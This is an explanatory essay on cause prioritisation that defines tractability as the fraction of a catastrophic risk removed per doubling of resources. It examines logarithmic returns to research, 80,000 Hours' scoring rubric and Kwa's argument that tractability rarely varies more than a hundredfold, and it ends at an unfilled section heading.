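# Tractability as risk reduced per doubling of resources: AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

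## What does "risk reduced per doubling of resources" mean?

Philanthropists, researchers and people choosing a career sometimes compare global problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war to find where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. This is called cause prioritisation. It is most common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The best-known tool for cause prioritisation is the ITN framework, which multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.

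Importance, or scale, is the amount of good that would come from solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would produce, and for years it had no agreed unit. The usual one now comes from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The guide calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the fraction of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources that go to it.

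A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage. Solving 1% of such a problem means making the catastrophe 1% less likely than it was. In what follows, p is the size of the risk, f is the fraction of it that one doubling of resources removes, and R is current annual spending on reducing it. The fraction f is an expected value. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% improvement, so f = 10% can describe a vaccine project that will probably achieve nothing.

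Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis, according to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, but cancer research gets about 100 times the money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million). If deaths are the right measure of importance, and doubling the budget would remove the same fraction of either disease, then a dollar for tuberculosis research does about 12 times as much good as a dollar for cancer research (100 ÷ 8). The assumption of equal fractions is a claim about tractability, and we can't confirm it from the death counts or the budgets.

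### The identity behind the three factors

The framework rests on one line of arithmetic, which EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum for effective altruists, sets out as three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, which is the quantity a donor wants.

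Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Oxford researcher who did most to put the framework into mathematical form, was quite open about this. In a 2016 talk Cotton-Barratt called the factorisation "mathematically trivial" and explained that he had simply added in a load of terms that cancel. His defence was that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. (Some critics reply that one might as well estimate the whole directly.)

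The neglectedness ratio is the easiest to calculate because it depends only on current spending. An extra dollar on top of a budget R is an increase of 100/R percent. Raising a $100 million budget by 1% costs $1 million, while raising a $10 billion budget by 1% costs $100 million. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, uses doublings to compare a problem that gets $1 billion a year with one that gets $10 billion. If doubling the budget solves 10% of either problem, the same proportional progress costs ten times as much for the better-funded one.

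The identity and the popular definition differ slightly on tractability. Strictly, the middle ratio in the identity is an elasticity, an economist's term for the proportional change in one thing that follows from a very small proportional change in another. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* writes the factors as derivatives along these lines, and notes that the identity then holds whatever the curve of progress against spending looks like. For the same reason, the identity can't tell us how future work will go. The popular definition uses a doubling, which averages over a long stretch of the curve, whereas an elasticity is the slope at the point where the field now stands. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about the curve's shape, usually logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress.

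### How tractability became a number

The early version had no numbers. In May 2013, Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving), a research project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) proposed asking three questions about each cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. Karnofsky was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. A first look at a cause would take about 20 hours.

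80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* adopted the labels in December 2013. It counted a cause as tractable if there were definite interventions "with strong evidence behind them", such as randomised trials, well-accepted theory or a track record. This test measures the quality of the evidence rather than the risk reduced per doubling of resources, so a long-shot research programme would do badly on it even if the expected progress were large. A companion list, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on each factor. Global health got a 5 for tractability, and global catastrophic risks, rated as a single cause, got a 2. 80,000 Hours warned that the numbers "do not correspond to any scale", so a 4 was not twice a 2 and multiplying the ratings would have been meaningless.

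The formula came a year later. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) estimates the value of research when nobody knows how much work a solution will take. It assumes that an extra dollar raises this year's chance of a solution by k/z, where z is the total spent on the problem so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. The three terms match those of the informal framework, with B as scale, 1/z as neglectedness and k as a numerical tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence for it.

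He estimated k by guessing the probability of success by the time spending has grown by some multiple, then dividing by the natural logarithm of that multiple. For nuclear fusion, he guessed a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as many resources as it has today. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so k is about 0.11. With an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and annual spending of $5 billion, each extra dollar would return about $22. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so a 50% chance spread evenly over them is 7.5% per doubling.

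People were slow to adopt the numerical definition. In January 2016, *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) still described the framework as a qualitative alternative to cost-effectiveness calculations. Robert Wiblin, who worked at 80,000 Hours, published the first edition of its comparison guide that April. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that, at that stage, two points in the final score already stood for a factor of ten, but the solvability part of the total was a qualitative judgement.

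That changed in February 2017, when 80,000 Hours (2017) announced a rewritten method that defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources could be expected to solve. Where progress is easy, 80,000 Hours suggested, a doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100%, and where progress is slow it might solve an additional 1%. The new definition clarified what people were estimating without giving them a better way to estimate it. The organisation said the change made the model "mathematically clean" but conceded that assigning the scores was still difficult.

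### The scoring rubric

Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale. Two points always stand for a factor of ten. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a user can add the three scores where the identity would have them multiply. The main columns look like this, with importance in the form that applies to extinction risks:

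| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk from solving the whole problem | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
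| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Scores in between work too. A solvability of 5 is about 3%, since the square root of ten is a little over three.

The neglectedness table also has columns for full-time staff and active supporters, with 1,000 staff scoring the same as $100 million. Users are meant to take the lowest score across the columns, since that is where most of the resources are. The guide's example of this rule mistakenly gives a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 workers a score of 4, but $10 billion scores 2 in the table. Two points represent a factor of ten, so a small slip can shift a problem's total substantially.

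The scale also needs a minimum level of resources. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the framework, points out that if nobody works on a problem, any work is an infinite percentage increase, and solvability becomes undefined. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. This is reasonable, but it means the neglectedness score of an obscure problem can depend partly on that assumption.

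The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems' total scores differ by 4 points or more, which is a factor of 100. It treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. It also says it doesn't believe the largest gaps its own scores produce, which are a factor of around 10,000.

### A worked example

In an invented example, p = 10%, f = 1% and R = $100 million a year. Doubling the budget costs another $100 million a year and removes 1% of the 10% risk, or 0.1 percentage points, which lowers it to 9.9%.

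A fall in risk from 10% to 9.9% is a relative reduction of 1% and an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points. "A doubling would cut the risk by 1%" can describe either this fall or a fall from 10% to 9%, which is ten times as large. For a risk of 1%, the two readings would differ by a factor of 100, since a cut of one percentage point would remove the risk altogether. Tractability is always the relative reduction, and multiplying it by the risk, p, gives the absolute reduction.

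If a donor can add only $1 million a year, that is a hundredth of a doubling. Simple division (p × f ÷ R, times $1 million) then gives a risk reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000.

Simple division treats every million within the doubling as equally useful. With logarithmic returns the early ones do more. The formula for the absolute reduction is then

p × f × log₂(new budget ÷ R)

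where log₂ counts doublings. Going from $100 million to $101 million is 0.0144 of a doubling and removes 0.00144 points. The last million, from $199 million to $200 million, removes only 0.00072. All hundred of them together remove 0.1 points, so the average is 0.001, the figure from simple division. The ratio of 1.44 at the margin is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, and it is the gap between a doubling and an elasticity that came up earlier. If returns are logarithmic everywhere, it is the same for every problem and drops out of any ranking. On the rubric it is worth about a third of a point.

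If the 10% is a risk of extinction, the summed score is 26, made up of 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness (from the $100 million) and 4 for solvability (from the 1%). 80,000 Hours also converts totals into the effect of one extra worker. At 28 points, that person reduces existential risk (the chance of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 0.001%, and at 24 points by 0.00001%. A total of 26 falls between the two, at 0.0001%. This agrees with the direct calculation. If 1,000 staff correspond to $100 million, one worker corresponds to $100,000, a tenth of the donor's million, and should remove a tenth of 0.001 percentage points, or 0.0001.

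The agreement shows only that the rubric is internally consistent; the inputs could still be wrong. The organisation calls the converted figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores for comparisons. In the scale column, "a reduction in the risk of extinction of 10%" could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the current risk; the example assumes percentage points. Reducing the risk of a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity but left the long-run future intact would score lower than 16, even at the same 10%.

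### Where the wording changes the answer

People can use different versions of this definition without noticing. The opening summary of the 80,000 Hours page refers to the fraction "of the problem" that a doubling would solve, while its section on solvability refers to the fraction "of the remaining problem". These are identical for one doubling starting today, but they differ for later doublings. Suppose f is 10%. If each doubling removes 10% of the original problem, ten doublings solve all of it. If each removes 10% of what remains, ten doublings leave 35% of the problem (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) and solve about 65%, and no number of further doublings solves it completely.

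How much the choice between these readings matters depends on f and on the number of doublings. At f = 1%, ten doublings solve 10% of the problem if f is a share of the original problem and 9.6% if it is a share of what remains, and no one can estimate f precisely enough for that difference to matter. Ten doublings would turn $100 million a year into roughly $100 billion, so either reading will do for a donor adding a few million. For someone asking how much of a risk a very large programme could remove, the choice is a substantive assumption about whether the last part of the problem is as easy to remove as the first. The rubric's table uses the original problem, since its column refers back to the problem as defined under scale.

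A bigger difficulty is that "resources" can mean either annual spending (a flow) or everything spent so far (a stock). The neglectedness table uses annual spending. Cotton-Barratt's basic formula divides by z, the stock, but the quick version he uses in the fusion estimate divides by this year's spending. When funding grows steadily, the stock is roughly annual spending divided by the growth rate, so a field that spends $100 million a year and has grown at 10% a year has spent about $1 billion in all. An extra $1 million is 1% of the flow but 0.1% of the stock. In this example, anyone who estimates f = 1% for one base and then divides by the other is wrong by a factor of ten.

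The right base depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours gives two examples in the notes to its career guide. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant spending is whatever falls within a two-year period. A malaria vaccine is a one-off solution, so the relevant total is all the research ever done on it. Most work on catastrophic risks is presumably a mixture of research, which accumulates, and monitoring and diplomacy, which need new funding every year.

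When resources are measured as a flow, the doubling also needs a duration, which the definition does not set. In the worked example, doubling the budget costs an extra $100 million for one year, or $2 billion for twenty years. If f = 1% describes the effect of the twenty-year programme, the 0.1 points cost twenty times as much as they appear to, and the donor's "extra $1 million" is $1 million a year for two decades.

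The measure also depends on whose effort counts. Direct effort is money or labour deliberately aimed at the problem. Indirect effort helps by accident, and it can be much larger: 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. Before 2017 the organisation tried to count indirect effort too, but this proved impractical. It now counts only direct effort and adjusts solvability to compensate. If most of the useful work is indirect, doubling the small amount of direct effort won't achieve much, so f should be low.

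This works if both factors use the same definition of effort. Suppose a problem receives $100 million of direct spending plus other work as useful as another $900 million, and doubling all of it would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct spending raises the total by a tenth, which on a logarithmic curve solves about 1.4%. So the estimate can be 10% for $1 billion or 1.4% for $100 million, which imply similar returns per dollar. Pairing the 10% with the $100 million overstates the return by a factor of seven to ten.

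The boundaries of the problem need the same care. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and that anyone with a motive could raise a problem's score by redefining it. Both p and R have to cover the same set of threats. An estimate that takes p from all pandemics, including natural ones, and R from only the few groups working on engineered pathogens will make the field look far more neglected than it is, whatever the value of f.

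## Why would each doubling of effort achieve about as much as the last?

Using the same value of f for a problem at every budget assumes that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt gives two arguments for this assumption. One is based on our ignorance of how hard a single problem is, and the other on how difficulty varies across the many problems in a field.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

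Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem with a fixed difficulty, D, the total resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. Building an economical fusion reactor might be roughly like this. A graph of progress against spending would be a single step, but nobody knows in advance where the step is. Expected progress is therefore a smooth curve, and its shape depends on what we believe about D.

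Suppose someone thinks D lies between $1 million and $1 trillion but has no idea where. They could give every factor of ten the same probability, so that D is as likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 billion and $1 trillion. This is called a log-uniform distribution. The range covers six factors of ten, each about 3.3 doublings, for a total of about 20 doublings. Each doubling therefore has about a 5% chance of being the one that solves the problem. If the range were only $1 billion to $1 trillion, there would be about ten doublings, each with about a 10% chance.

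In general, if x and y are the bottom and top of the range, then

chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Doubling total spending, z, adds log 2 ÷ log(y/x) to the chance of success, whatever z was. The chance of success from one more dollar is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm, so it halves whenever z doubles. But each doubling also takes twice as many dollars as the one before, so the added chance stays the same.

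Real beliefs about D are probably humped rather than flat. Cotton-Barratt defends the box by arguing that someone who doesn't know D to within a factor of ten can't have a very narrow hump. In his illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that you wouldn't put more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X, for any X. The three-order box just fails, since it puts a third of the probability in each factor of ten. A box has to cover at least 3.3 orders of magnitude to pass, which caps the chance per doubling at about 9%.

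Those are the odds before anyone starts work. Once a field has spent z without success, we know that D is greater than z, so the range of possible values for D narrows. In the six-order example, a field that had gone from $1 million to $1 billion without a solution would have ten doublings left, each now with a 10% chance. It seems perverse that failure makes the next doubling look more promising, but this happens because the upper limit was fixed at $1 trillion in advance. Someone who has seen $1 billion spent without a solution may well decide that the limit was too low, and raising it brings the estimate back down.

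Another version has no upper limit. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used it to estimate when researchers would have a clear path to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If we know nothing about the scale of D, our beliefs shouldn't change when we measure it in cents rather than dollars, and only a power law has this property. After z has been spent in vain, the result is a Pareto distribution. The chance that the problem is still unsolved when spending reaches some larger amount z′ is (z/z′)^α, where α is a positive number that is smaller for harder problems. Setting z′ to 2z gives

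chance of success in the next doubling, given failure so far = 1 − 2^(−α)

An α of 1 gives 50%, 0.15 gives about 10% and 0.074 gives about 5%. Past spending no longer appears in the formula, so the chance is the same for a young field as for an old one. Here f is a share of the remaining problem, whereas in the box it is a share of the original problem.

Both versions assume that a solution exists, so someone who gives that a 50% chance should halve the result. Neither version determines how large f is, because f depends on the width of the box or on α, and both are guesses. (Cotton-Barratt finds the width easier to guess, and suggests estimating α from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.) The models only give a reason to expect f to stay roughly constant as spending grows.

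### A field with many problems

The history of one all-or-nothing problem would show no progress and then complete success, rather than a logarithmic curve. For a whole field, Cotton-Barratt makes the stronger claim that progress measured afterwards should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the difficulties of the field's problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable to solve, and that no single problem is worth far more than the rest.

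Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. The easiest ten cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. If a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it, solving each batch does about as much good as solving the one before, at ten times the cost.

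In this example, researchers start with the easiest problem, which Cotton-Barratt calls difficulty-based selection. If they knew the benefits as well as the difficulties, they would use optimal selection and start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If they knew neither, they might use naive selection and work on every problem at once with equal resources. Real researchers know something but not everything, so he expects their results to fall between the optimal and the naive. Optimal selection gives roughly logarithmic returns over a central range, provided the benefits vary much less than the difficulties. Naive selection departs further from logarithmic returns, and he used a spreadsheet to see how far.

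The spreadsheet had 100 equally valuable problems. The first took 1 unit of resources and each later one took 5% more than the one before, so the hardest took 125. (He gives the total as 2,484 units, which leaves out the last problem; it should be about 2,610.) Under naive selection, the field had solved 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000. If returns were logarithmic, this fivefold increase in resources would have cut the marginal return to 1/5, and it fell to about 1/4. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units the marginal return should have halved, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4.

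If researchers had taken the same problems one at a time, easiest first, the match would have been much closer. The marginal return would have fallen to 1/4.6 over the first stretch and almost exactly halved over the second. Under naive selection the return stays higher because each solved problem frees resources for the rest, and by the end few problems are left to share them. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it answers old ones. When he doubled the number of problems to 200, which spreads the difficulties over four orders of magnitude instead of two, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units.

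The spreadsheet can't test its most important assumption, that difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, because Cotton-Barratt built it in. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that explanations based on doing the easiest work first largely assume their conclusion. It offers another explanation, based on search. If every step of a plan has several options, the number of possible plans multiplies with each extra step that a planner looks ahead. If each extra step also improves the plan by a similar amount, gains grow with the logarithm of effort. This seems plausible for planning and some kinds of reasoning, but less so for negotiating a treaty.

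The curve changes if opportunities are distributed differently. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that donors fund the most cost-effective opportunities first, and that the amount of money a cause can absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law. The value of an extra dollar then falls as spending grows, in proportion to (total spending)^(−η), where η depends on how quickly good opportunities give way to mediocre ones. Returns are logarithmic only when η is 1. The essay reports that Coefficient Giving assumes logarithmic returns to its grantmaking by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for the charities that GiveWell recommends. At that value, each doubling does about 54% more good than the one before. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt accepted that something like this might describe funding opportunities, since there are always plenty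 of mediocre projects to fund, but he still leaned towards the log-uniform model for research breakthroughs.

### What the record of research shows

If returns are logarithmic, a field that doubles its spending every decade should make about the same amount of progress each decade. If progress slows while spending keeps growing at the same pace, returns are diminishing more steeply than logarithmically, and if it speeds up, less steeply.

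Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, offered four kinds of evidence: drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Experience curves relate a technology's unit cost to the total amount ever produced, and they are logarithmic if we measure progress as percentage cuts in cost.

Drug research is the best-known case. Jack Scannell of the University of Edinburgh helped coin the term "Eroom's law" for its declining productivity ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of improving computer chips). According to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year while spending rose about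 a hundredfold, as expected if returns are logarithmic. Spending doubled roughly every nine years, and each doubling brought 180 to 270 new drugs.

Annual approvals of novel drugs have roughly doubled since 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 in 2025. If returns were logarithmic, this could happen only if spending had also started to grow about twice as fast; otherwise, returns are diminishing more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies. Part of the change is that companies now work more on rare diseases, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients. The average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch has also kept rising, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*.

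The match before 2010 is weaker support for Cotton-Barratt's model than it looks, because Scannell's explanation is only partly about harder problems. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but remain just as effective, so a new drug has to beat a growing number of good generics. This pushes companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in patients. Regulators and doctors have also abandoned some productive methods for good ethical reasons, such as the freewheeling experiments on patients of the 1950s. Work on nuclear risk or AI safety doesn't obviously face anything like competition from generics. The value of drugs is also very uneven, which breaks the model's assumption that no single success dominates. A tally of approvals counts the mRNA vaccines against COVID no more heavily than a drug that few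 people ever take.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) covers a wider range of cases. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For diseases, it uses the number of publications in place of the number of researchers. It finds that productivity fell in almost every case. But logarithmic returns require output per researcher to fall, so this finding is compatible with them. To test the model, we need to know how the rate of progress changed, which we can calculate by dividing the factor by which research effort rose by the factor by which productivity fell.

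| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in the rate of progress | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, % growth | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | none | logarithmic |
| Corn yield, % growth | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | down 56% | steeper |
| Soybean yield, % growth | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | up 25% | slightly flatter |
| Cotton yield, % growth | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | nearly tripled | flatter |
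| Wheat yield, % growth | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | down 48% | steeper |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | down 4% | logarithmic |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | down 28% | somewhat steeper |
| US productivity, % growth | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | down 44% | steeper |

The crop rows count only research on seeds, and the disease rows count only publications on clinical trials. The test is also crude, because each row compares the two ends of a period and assumes that research grew fairly steadily in between. Still, research effort grew 6- to 24-fold in these cases, while the rate of progress at most tripled and never fell by much more than half. Logarithmic returns describe this reasonably well, and much better than the assumption that twice the research gives twice the progress.

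The match depends heavily on how we measure progress, though. The chip row is logarithmic when progress is measured as percentage growth. Counted in transistors, chips improved by a larger amount every year, and each doubling of research achieved vastly more than the last. Corn, by contrast, looks logarithmic when progress is measured in bushels per acre. Its percentage growth more than halved, but yields roughly doubled, so the extra bushels per acre gained each year stayed about the same.

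Bloom and colleagues summarise their cases with an equation that has the same feature. In it, the growth rate of a technology's level A is proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of all the research done so far then eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β). Their β for chips is 0.2, so a doubling multiplies chip density by 32. For the whole US economy β is 3.4, and a doubling raises productivity by about 23%. If we count progress in percentages, the curve is logarithmic for every positive β, so fitting the equation can't test whether returns really are logarithmic. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected to this yardstick ("why should that be the benchmark?") when the working paper came out.

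For catastrophic risks, the unit is fixed because f is a share of the risk. But no one has recorded how much risk each decade of work removed, so the evidence has to come by analogy from fields with other units. Life expectancy may be the closest match, since people care about it directly. It has risen by about 1.8 years per decade in the US since 1950. Bloom and colleagues note that steady exponential growth in income goes with steady arithmetic gains in life expectancy, which is a logarithmic pattern, but many things besides research contributed to those gains.

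The main challenge to their conclusion is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input rose. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, puts the rise at 50% since 1977, though with enough variation that the true trend might be flat. Breakthrough patents, whose text resembles later patents but not earlier ones, tripled per research dollar. If patents measure ideas well, twice the research produces about twice the ideas, and returns diminish much more slowly than logarithmic returns would.

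The decline in their data was in firms' growth after accounting for patents. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which less productive firms keep their share of sales. So the case for logarithmic returns is stronger for outcomes than for ideas, and it depends partly on what happens after the research is done. A risk falls only when somebody adopts the safer design or signs the treaty, so I expect outcomes to be the better guide here, but the obstacles to adoption won't be the ones that slow firms.

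### Where the approximation breaks down

A logarithmic curve can't hold when spending on a field is very low or very high. Taken literally, it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. In the box model, spending below the lower limit has no chance of success, so doubling it from $1 to $2 achieves nothing. Real fields may also start slowly. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, and less productive after that. At the high end, a field that solves 5% of its original problem with each doubling has nothing left to solve after twenty doublings.

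Returns can also depart from the logarithmic pattern in the middle of the range when people partly know how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part known to take 1,000 units. The task can't be finished with less than 1,000 units, but success may be quite likely soon after that point. Another problem might have a slow, reliable method that takes 100,000 units, plus some hope of a shortcut. Returns are then roughly logarithmic while people look for the shortcut, and the chance of success jumps when spending reaches 100,000. If one discovery matters far more than everything else in a field, he recommends going back to the model of a single problem.

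Cotton-Barratt uses logarithmic returns when he wants a fast answer or doesn't know enough to do better. They are a prior, which we should replace with a better estimate when we know how a problem works. He contrasts fusion with giving a laptop to every child, whose total cost we can estimate fairly well. If each laptop costs about the same, twice the money buys laptops for twice as many children until every child has one. A known threshold or deadline is also a reason to work out the returns directly.

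## How much can tractability differ from one problem to another?

Even if returns within each problem are logarithmic, f could be 10% for one problem and 0.01% for another. The 80,000 Hours rubric allows for a difference that large, since its solvability scores cover four orders of magnitude. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) argues that the realistic range is much narrower.

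Kwa's essay opens with an imagined conversation in which Amy thinks one cause is 300 times larger in scale than another. Bernard agrees, but says the larger one might be 100 times less tractable, which would reduce the difference to a factor of three. As a real example of a 300-fold difference, Kwa compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war over the next century with the roughly 30% that many AI alignment researchers give for AI. Kwa thinks Bernard's factor of 100 is a very strong claim, even though it sounds like an ordinary discount for difficulty.

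### The argument for a factor of 100

Kwa takes f = 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable has an f of 1%, so solving an expected 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved at all are easier than this. He expects 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859.

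A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline has an f of 100%, so one doubling of resources solves it. Kwa says we rarely find easier problems that are also reasonably large and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore lie between 1% and 100%, the figures 80,000 Hours suggested in 2017 for slow and easy problems respectively. Kwa acknowledges that the true range might be closer to a factor of 1,000 than 100.

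The lowest scores on the rubric do look strange when we work out their implications. Suppose a problem gets $1 million a year and f is 0.1%. Raising the budget to $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, takes about 27 doublings and solves 2.7% of the problem. If f is 0.01%, it solves 0.27%. Giving a problem one of these scores therefore implies that humanity could solve very little of it even by devoting all its output to it, which is a much stronger claim than that the problem is hard.

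Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that one of Kwa's two examples, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026 by Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. This fits Kwa's view that famously hard problems are seldom hopeless, but it doesn't show what f was in 2022, because the successful effort was largely a new kind of labour and there is no obvious way to express it as doublings of the old kind.

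If f varies this little, importance and neglectedness will often vary more. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* reports that, over the past decade, experience has led the funder to put much more weight on importance than on the other factors, even when the problems are challenging.

### What the argument assumes

A reader of Kwa's essay wrote tractability out in algebra. Let u(r) be the good done by putting r resources into a problem, and u_total the good done by solving all of it. If R is the amount spent now, importance is u_total and neglectedness is 1/R. Multiplying both by tractability, T, has to give u′(R), the good done by the next dollar. So

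T = u′(R) × R ÷ u_total

Here T is the elasticity, and f is about 0.69T if returns are logarithmic. In that case, u′(R) is a constant, c, divided by R. The Rs cancel, leaving T = c ÷ u_total, which stays the same as the field grows but could still be very different for another problem.

Suppose two problems are equally important and an extra dollar does as much good in one as in the other, but one already gets 1,000 times as much money. The formula then implies that the better-funded problem is 1,000 times more tractable. The reader who raised this example had the direction reversed. If governments and donors were good at moving money to where it did the most good, there would be many such pairs, and tractability would vary as widely as the ratio of funding to importance. Kwa's rule therefore depends on the world being fairly bad at allocating money.

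Kwa replied by appealing to the model in which nobody knows how hard a problem is. In that model, Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance caps f at about 9%. Even a cost range of twelve orders of magnitude, from $1,000 to $1 quadrillion, covers only 40 doublings and gives an f of 2.5%. Ignorance of the cost alone therefore makes f vary by much less than a factor of 100.

To get a really low f, we need some other reason to think that extra resources won't help. The problem may be impossible, or the available methods may reach only a small part of it. A rough formula that includes both is

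f ≈ (chance that the work can succeed at all) × (share of the problem it could ever solve) ÷ (number of doublings)

The last term can't vary much, but the first two can be as small as we like.

### Kwa's exceptions

Some problems may be unsolvable in theory. Kwa notes that nobody researches teleportation, because the laws of physics might forbid it. Other problems may be solvable, but nobody has a plan of attack. Kwa quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, on why his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity: "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." Doubling the number of teleportation researchers would achieve almost nothing, and the extra researchers might do better to study another part of physics in case it leads to a new theory.

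This exception may apply to part of AI safety as well as to science fiction. A commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, had similarly said that it saw no promising approach to the core problem of AI risk. Anyone who agrees can't use the 1% floor for that problem.

Problems with a known cost are an exception of a different kind. Kwa's example is a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. Suppose removing all of it costs $10,000, at a steady rate. Someone who has spent $100 so far can double that and remove another 1% of the pile, while someone who has spent $1,000 can double it and remove another 10%. So f depends entirely on how much they have already spent, though every dollar removes the same 0.01%. For such problems Kwa replaces tractability and neglectedness with a single number, absolute tractability, which is the fraction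 of the problem solved per extra dollar. (One reader objected that even here returns diminish eventually, because only so many trucks fit in a backyard.)

Another commenter gave the more serious example of a COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance of solving the problem, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distribution to billions of people. Early money can still help by attracting later money, but in this case far more than $2 million was obviously coming anyway.

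### Are neglected problems neglected for a reason?

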